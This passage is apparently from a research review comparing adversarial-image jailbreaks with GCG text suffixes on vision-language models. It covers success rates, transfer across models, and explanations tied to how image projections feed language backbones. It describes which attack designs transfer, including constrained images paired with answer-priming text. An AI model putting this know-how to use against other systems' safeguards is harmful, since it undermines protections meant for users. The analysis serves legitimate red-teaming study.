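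A similarity of 0.63 is still too low for the suffix to be reproducing the image's vectors. It corresponds to an angle of about 51 degrees, and two vectors of equal length at that angle are about 0.86 times that length apart. Either a wide range of vectors has the same effect on the model, or some converted suffixes happen to work and the experimenters found them by trying several.

The second possibility would seriously weaken the comparison. In the 2024 version, the researchers tried several of their own suffixes but only one from GCG. If, for example, each of three suffixes worked independently on half the requests, at least one would work on 87.5% of them. If the later results were produced the same way, part of the ten-point lead on Llama 2 comes from extra attempts. A fair test would give GCG several suffixes too, although the large difference in running time would probably remain.

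The success rates are also less one-sided than the averages suggest. On Llama 2, the image route beat GCG on new requests from the same class in six of the nine classes, tied in two, and lost in one. The loss was in the hate class, where the percentages are consistent with a difference of one request in a test set of 15. On requests from other classes, GCG was slightly ahead overall and led in five of the nine. The paper's abstract claims that the image route generalizes better across classes, which is true on InternLM2.5 but not on Llama 2.

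The results on *HarmBench* need checking for a different reason. Ji and colleagues report success on 72.0% of its 400 requests to Llama 2, compared with 32.0% for GCG. Small models can seldom comply with the 100 copyright requests. If none of those succeeded, the suffixes must have worked on 96% of the rest, well above their 84.7% success rate on the AdvBench requests. HarmBench's requests with added context are easier on Llama 2, so the reported result is possible, but it would be more convincing if another group reproduced it.

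GCG, the benchmark here, is also slow for a text search. In the same study, an attack that combines a written prompt with random token changes took 0.78 hours per class on Llama 2, about a fourteenth of GCG's time. It did worse than GCG on the AdvBench requests (47.3% against 74.7% on new requests from the same class) but much better on *HarmBench* (67.5% against 32.0%). So some of the 30-fold difference comes from how GCG tests candidates, and a text attacker can reduce the difference without using vectors.

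## Whether images and suffixes work on other models

Someone who holds a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing, so an optimized image or suffix gives them something new mainly if it also works on a model whose weights they don't have. An attack that works only on the model used to make it still reveals a weakness in that model, but it is much less of a threat to closed models. In most tests, suffixes have transferred to other models better than images have, though less reliably than their best results suggest.

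### Chameleon's attacks on two other models

Rando and colleagues took universal images and GCG suffixes that they had optimized on Chameleon-7B and tried them on two other models. One was Chameleon-30B, a larger model from the same family. The other was LLaVA-1.6, an adapter model, in a version built on Llama 3. They used 1, 10 or 20 requests to make each input and tested it on 80 others:

| Attack | Requests used to make it | Chameleon-30B | LLaVA-1.6 |
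|---|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | 0.0% | 8.8% |
| Images, all six | 1, 10 or 20 | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| GCG suffix | 1 | 2.5% | 21.3% |
| GCG suffix | 10 | 6.3% | 41.3% |
| GCG suffix | 20 | 5.0% | 7.5% |

On LLaVA, each image succeeded on eight requests, one more than with no attack. Images made for a single request did no better when tested on that request. The best suffix succeeded on 33 requests (41.3%), but the one made from 20 requests succeeded on only six, fewer than with no attack. The three suffixes average about 23%, which is a fairer estimate of what an attacker could expect from one GCG run than the best suffix's rate.

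Chameleon-30B is a less informative target. It refused 98.8% of the requests without an attack, and even the best suffix got harmful answers to only five of them.

Three of the six images also had little chance of transferring. The attackers made them with the version of the tokenizer substitute whose images failed even on Chameleon-7B when the substitute was absent, and LLaVA has no place for the substitute. The other three images are a fairer test, but they also failed on both new models.

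### Images tested on over 40 models

Two target models are too few to tell whether images transfer badly in general. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine et al., 2025; first posted July 2024) covers more than 40 open models. Most came from Prismatic, a suite of adapter models that combine different vision encoders, backbones and training data. The researchers also built 18 new ones on more recent backbones, including Llama 3 and Gemma.

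The researchers optimized each image for 50,000 steps, far more than most image attacks use. They tried three sets of requests and target answers. The AdvBench targets were the usual compliant openings, while the other two sets contained actual harmful answers, so the short target prefix can't be the only reason for the results. Claude 3 Opus scored each response on how harmful and useful it was, and the researchers converted the scores to a 0–100% scale. The percentages below are averages of these scores, not success rates.

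The first experiment attacked 30 models one at a time. Each image jailbroke the model it was made on in fewer than 500 optimization steps, whether or not the language backbone had been safety-trained. The images had almost no effect on other models, and sharing a vision encoder or language backbone with the attacked model made no difference.

Attacking several models at once is a standard way to improve transfer, and Zou and colleagues used it for suffixes. Schaeffer and colleagues optimized one image on each of three different groups of eight models. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group, including on new requests, but none outside it. Jailbreaking eight models took about as many optimization steps as jailbreaking one.

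That last result suggests why the larger group didn't help. The images were 512 by 512 pixels, which allows roughly 10^1,900,000 different pictures, compared with about 10^100 GCG suffixes. With so many possible images, gradient descent may find one that jailbreaks all eight models without exploiting anything they have in common. Schaeffer and colleagues offer this as a conjecture, and suggest that restricting the image might improve transfer more than adding models.

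### Transfer between close relatives

Images did transfer between models that were nearly the same. In one test, four models started from the same encoder, the same Vicuna backbone and the same initial connection between them, but three received extra training data. An image made on the first model scored about 87.5% on that model and raised the score on the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%.

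Another test tried the image on versions of the same model that had been trained further on the same data. The image became steadily less effective as training continued. After three passes through the data instead of one, the score was about 40%, not far above the 30% without an attack.

Adding a training stage, which sounds like just as minor a change, stopped transfer completely. Developers can train the connection and the backbone together from the start, or they can train the connection alone first and then train both. An image made on a model trained the first way had no effect on one trained the second way, even though both started from identical parts. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the extra stage amounts to starting the joint training with a different connection. They take this as a strong hint that transfer depends on how image features enter the language model.

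Larger groups did help when every model in the group was a close relative of the target. With eight relatives, the score on the target came close to the maximum, except when the target was the model trained in two stages. An attacker is unlikely to have eight near-copies of a closed model, but might have them if the target is a commercial product that a company made by lightly retraining a public model.

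Schaeffer and colleagues failed to find transferable images despite serious efforts, but they don't claim that such images are impossible. They say that more sophisticated attacks might have changed the results.

### How well suffixes transfer

People expected images to transfer between models largely because GCG's text suffixes had. In 2023, Zou and colleagues used GCG to optimize suffixes on two sizes of Vicuna and on Guanaco, all open models, and then tried them on commercial models. They report success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on PaLM-2 and 2.1% on Claude.

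The high rates may also partly reflect transfer between related models. Vicuna's developers trained it on ChatGPT's outputs, and Zou and colleagues suggest this as a reason the suffixes worked much better on OpenAI's models. The 2.1% on Claude may be closer to what an attacker can expect from an unrelated model, though Claude could also have been better at refusing.

These rates are also best cases. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, a later paper on why some attacks transfer, reports a gain of around 24 points across GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1 and PaLM-2 from a suffix made on Vicuna. When Schaeffer and colleagues cite GCG's transfer, they also cite a dissenting 2024 paper by Meade, Patel and Reddy, *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. The commercial models all date from 2023 or earlier, so the rates are evidence that suffixes can transfer, but not of how well they work on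 current models.

### An earlier claim that images transfer

In February 2024, five months before Schaeffer and colleagues posted their negative result, Niu and colleagues reported what they called strong transfer for images. They optimized images on three versions of MiniGPT-4 and tested them on four other models with 100 new AdvBench requests. Besides direct harmful answers, they counted two weaker kinds of response as successes. In one, the model partly answered the request and partly described harmful content in the image. In the other, it repeated or rephrased the request without adding much.

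Their headline rates combine two images made with different random seeds. Separating the kinds of success changes the picture considerably:

| Target model | One image, direct answers | One image, all successes | Two images, direct answers | Two images, all successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 55% | 55% | 59% | 59% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 18% | 41% | 25% | 59% |
| LLaVA | 25% | 25% | 28% | 28% |
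| InstructBLIP | 2% | 24% | 6% | 33% |

On InstructBLIP nearly all the successes were of the weaker kinds. On MiniGPT-v2, more than half were.

The bigger problem is that Niu and colleagues give no success rates for these models without an attack. Zong and colleagues found that MiniGPT-v2 answered 19% of harmful requests with no image. The tests differ, so the comparison is rough, but one adversarial image that got direct answers to 18% may have added nothing. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the reported rate of about 25% for LLaVA is close to what they saw from their own models without an attack. They also took a request that Niu and colleagues had given as an example of successful transfer to LLaVA, sent it with no image, and got an almost identical answer.

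Differences in how the studies judged responses could explain more of the disagreement. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the earlier study counted any response that didn't open with a refusal phrase as a success, so an image that made the model write nonsense would also count. Niu and colleagues describe a stricter rule, under which irrelevant answers fail, but they don't explain how they sorted responses into their three categories.

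Schaeffer and colleagues also wonder whether the earlier images started out as harmful pictures, such as a grenade, which would make it easier for the model to produce something that counted as a successful jailbreak. This seems less convincing, since Niu and colleagues say they could start this attack from a uniform grey image.

These objections explain the results on three of the four targets well. They don't fully explain the result on mPLUG-Owl2, where one image got direct answers to 55% of requests. Either mPLUG-Owl2 complies with about half of AdvBench without an attack, or the image transferred. A single run with a harmless picture would show which.

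### Shared inputs and private representations

By 2025, adversarial images had failed to transfer to other models in two studies, while adversarial text had transferred in a well-known one. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) proposed that attacks on the input data can transfer because models trained on similar data learn to respond to the same inputs in similar ways. They argued that attacks on a model's internal representation of the input usually can't, because each model represents inputs differently. They tested this explanation in four settings.

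The first was a proof about two simple networks. One network computes

f(x) = w · φ(x)

where φ(x) is its internal representation of the input x, a list of H numbers, and w is a fixed list of weights. The other network represents everything differently, as Q⁻¹φ(x), where Q is an invertible matrix, and it uses the weights Qᵀw to compensate. The two changes cancel, so both networks give the same output for every input.

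If an attacker changes x, both outputs change by exactly the same amount. But if the attacker adds a vector d to the representation, the outputs change by different amounts:

first network: w · d

second network: w · (Qd)

If H is 2, w and d are both (1, 0), and Q is a quarter turn, the attack changes the first network's output by 1 and the second's by 0, even though the two networks are indistinguishable in ordinary use.

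With a random rotation, the second network is as likely to move in the wrong direction as the right one. For the most efficient attack on the first network, the average size of the effect on the second, as a fraction of the original, is about

√( 2 / (πH) )

That is about 1.2% for H = 4,096, a common size in 7-billion-parameter language models. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a random rotation, so the proof shows how transfer could fail but not how often it does.

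The second test used ten image classifiers with the same design, trained on the same small photographs from different random seeds. Pixel noise made using some of the classifiers fooled the others nearly as often. Noise added to an internal layer worked equally well on the classifiers used to make it but mostly failed on the others. The first layer was a partial exception, perhaps because the classifiers hadn't yet diverged much there.

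The third test used language models. Gupta and colleagues optimized 80 vectors that were placed before the request and did not have to match any tokens. They then tried them on other models whose token vectors have the same length. The optimized vectors often jailbroke the attacked model but hardly ever affected the others. The researchers list as a limitation that success varied a lot between random seeds, even on the attacked model. For the text version of the attack, they relied on GCG's published transfer results, which came from different models.

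The fourth test is the most useful for comparing images with suffixes because it used 16 of the Prismatic models, the suite on which images had failed. The attackers optimized one GCG suffix on two models at a time and tried it, with no image, on the other 14. Success rates for a single suffix ranged from 0% to 100%. Suffixes seemed to transfer better to models with the same language backbone as the models they were optimized on.

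Some Prismatic backbones, such as Vicuna and the base version of Llama 2, have had little or no safety training, so suffixes may have succeeded on them easily. But images failed on these same models, even when the attackers optimized them on eight models instead of two. The comparison is imperfect because the image and text tests used different judges and the text tests included no picture, but it is still good evidence that suffixes transfer better than images within one family of adapter models.

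### Why an image can behave like an internal attack

Every model that accepts an adversarial image receives the same pixels, so the image is an attack on the input under the proof's definitions. Gupta and colleagues nevertheless put it in the other category, because the backbone receives only the vectors the projection produces, and the attacker has in effect used the image to set them.

Different models' projections turn the same image into different vectors. Gupta and colleagues passed 100 ordinary photographs through pairs of models and found no pair whose vectors were similar just after the projection. When two models had the same language backbone, their vectors became similar by the last layer. Each backbone had evidently learned to interpret its own projection's output and might not be able to interpret another's.

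Every model also has its own embeddings for text. But language models train on much the same text, so they learn to treat a given string similarly even if their vectors for it are unrelated. This similarity can help a suffix work on other models.

To test whether the projection was responsible, the researchers bypassed it by directly optimizing the image vectors it normally outputs, against the language model alone. These vectors did transfer to other models, which supports the explanation.

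They also tested whether attacks on representations transfer between models with similar representations, using 13 versions of one Llama 3 model from different points in fine-tuning. Internal vectors from any two versions had a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for models from different developers. Vectors optimized on one version transferred consistently to others, often working as well there as on the original. This fits the partial success that Schaeffer and colleagues had with closely related models. A second measure of similarity separated the groups less clearly, since some pairs of unrelated models scored as high as pairs of fine-tuned versions.

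The explanation accounts for most of the results on adapter models, but it depends heavily on which category an image is assigned to. A change to pixels doesn't always act like an internal attack, since pixel noise transferred between the image classifiers. It probably transferred because those classifiers had learned almost the same function of the pixels. Two vision-language models may produce similar outputs for ordinary photographs, because their developers trained them to, and still produce very different outputs for optimized noise.

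Chameleon has no projection, and its two sizes probably use the same image tokenizer, so they would receive an adversarial image as the same tokens. The image would then be about as much a shared input as a suffix is, yet no image transferred to Chameleon-30B. Gupta and colleagues, who didn't study fusion models, suggest that the two sizes may represent images differently. Chameleon-30B refuses nearly everything, so the test is weak evidence either way.

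### More transferable images in 2026

Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, report images that transfer much better. Their attack, UltraBreak, uses one image for all requests and needs only one model to make it, here Qwen2-VL-7B. They tested it on five other open models, with another language model as the judge. It succeeded on an average of 52.2% of AdvBench requests, compared with 6.0% without an attack.

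The same test reproduced the earlier failures to transfer. Wang and colleagues' combined image and text attack succeeded on 70.0% of AdvBench requests to the model it was made on and 5.2% on other models. The corpus image averaged 5.6% on other models, but it had no effect on Qwen2-VL-7B, the model it was made on, so there was no effect to transfer.

UltraBreak also adds text to the request, telling the model how to begin its answer. To find out how much the image contributes, Cui and colleagues ran the text alone on four of the five target models:

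| Target model | No attack | Added text alone | Added text and image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.9% | 10.4% | 71.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 35.8% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 2.1% | 2.1% | 30.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6 (Mistral backbone) | 21.4% | 91.2% | 92.9% |

On LLaVA, the text accounted for nearly all of the attack's success. On the other three models, adding the image raised the success rate by 28 to 62 percentage points. An image optimized without the measures meant to help it transfer averaged only about 30% across the same four models, close to the 26% for text alone, so merely including an optimized image doesn't explain the gain.

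The attack also raised scores under a second scoring method, StrongREJECT. On its scale from 0 to 1, the average rose from 0.02 to 0.55 on Qwen-VL-Chat and from 0.02 to 0.19 on GLM-4.1V. An average of 0.19 is still low, so many of GLM-4.1V's answers were probably refusals or of little use.

If the result holds up, images can transfer between models that are not closely related, which the earlier studies did not achieve. The result fits the conjecture by Schaeffer and colleagues that unrestricted images have too much freedom, since UltraBreak limits what the image can look like. It may also fit the explanation based on shared inputs. The images contain shapes that resemble writing, and Cui and colleagues argue that many vision-language models can recognize these because their developers trained them to read text in pictures. Such an image would depend more on this shared ability and less on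 the vectors of one particular projection.

The evidence for closed models is much thinner. Cui and colleagues tried three small commercial models on a set of requests from which they had removed the most harmful:

| Target model | No attack | UltraBreak |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 26.0% | 38.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 28.0% | 42.0% |
| Claude-3-haiku | 6.0% | 16.0% |

The percentages are consistent with about 50 requests per model, so the gains come to six, seven and five requests. Each gain alone could easily be chance, but together they are about two and a half standard errors from zero, so some real effect is likely. However, the figures measure the combined effect of the image and the added text, and on LLaVA the text worked almost as well without the image.
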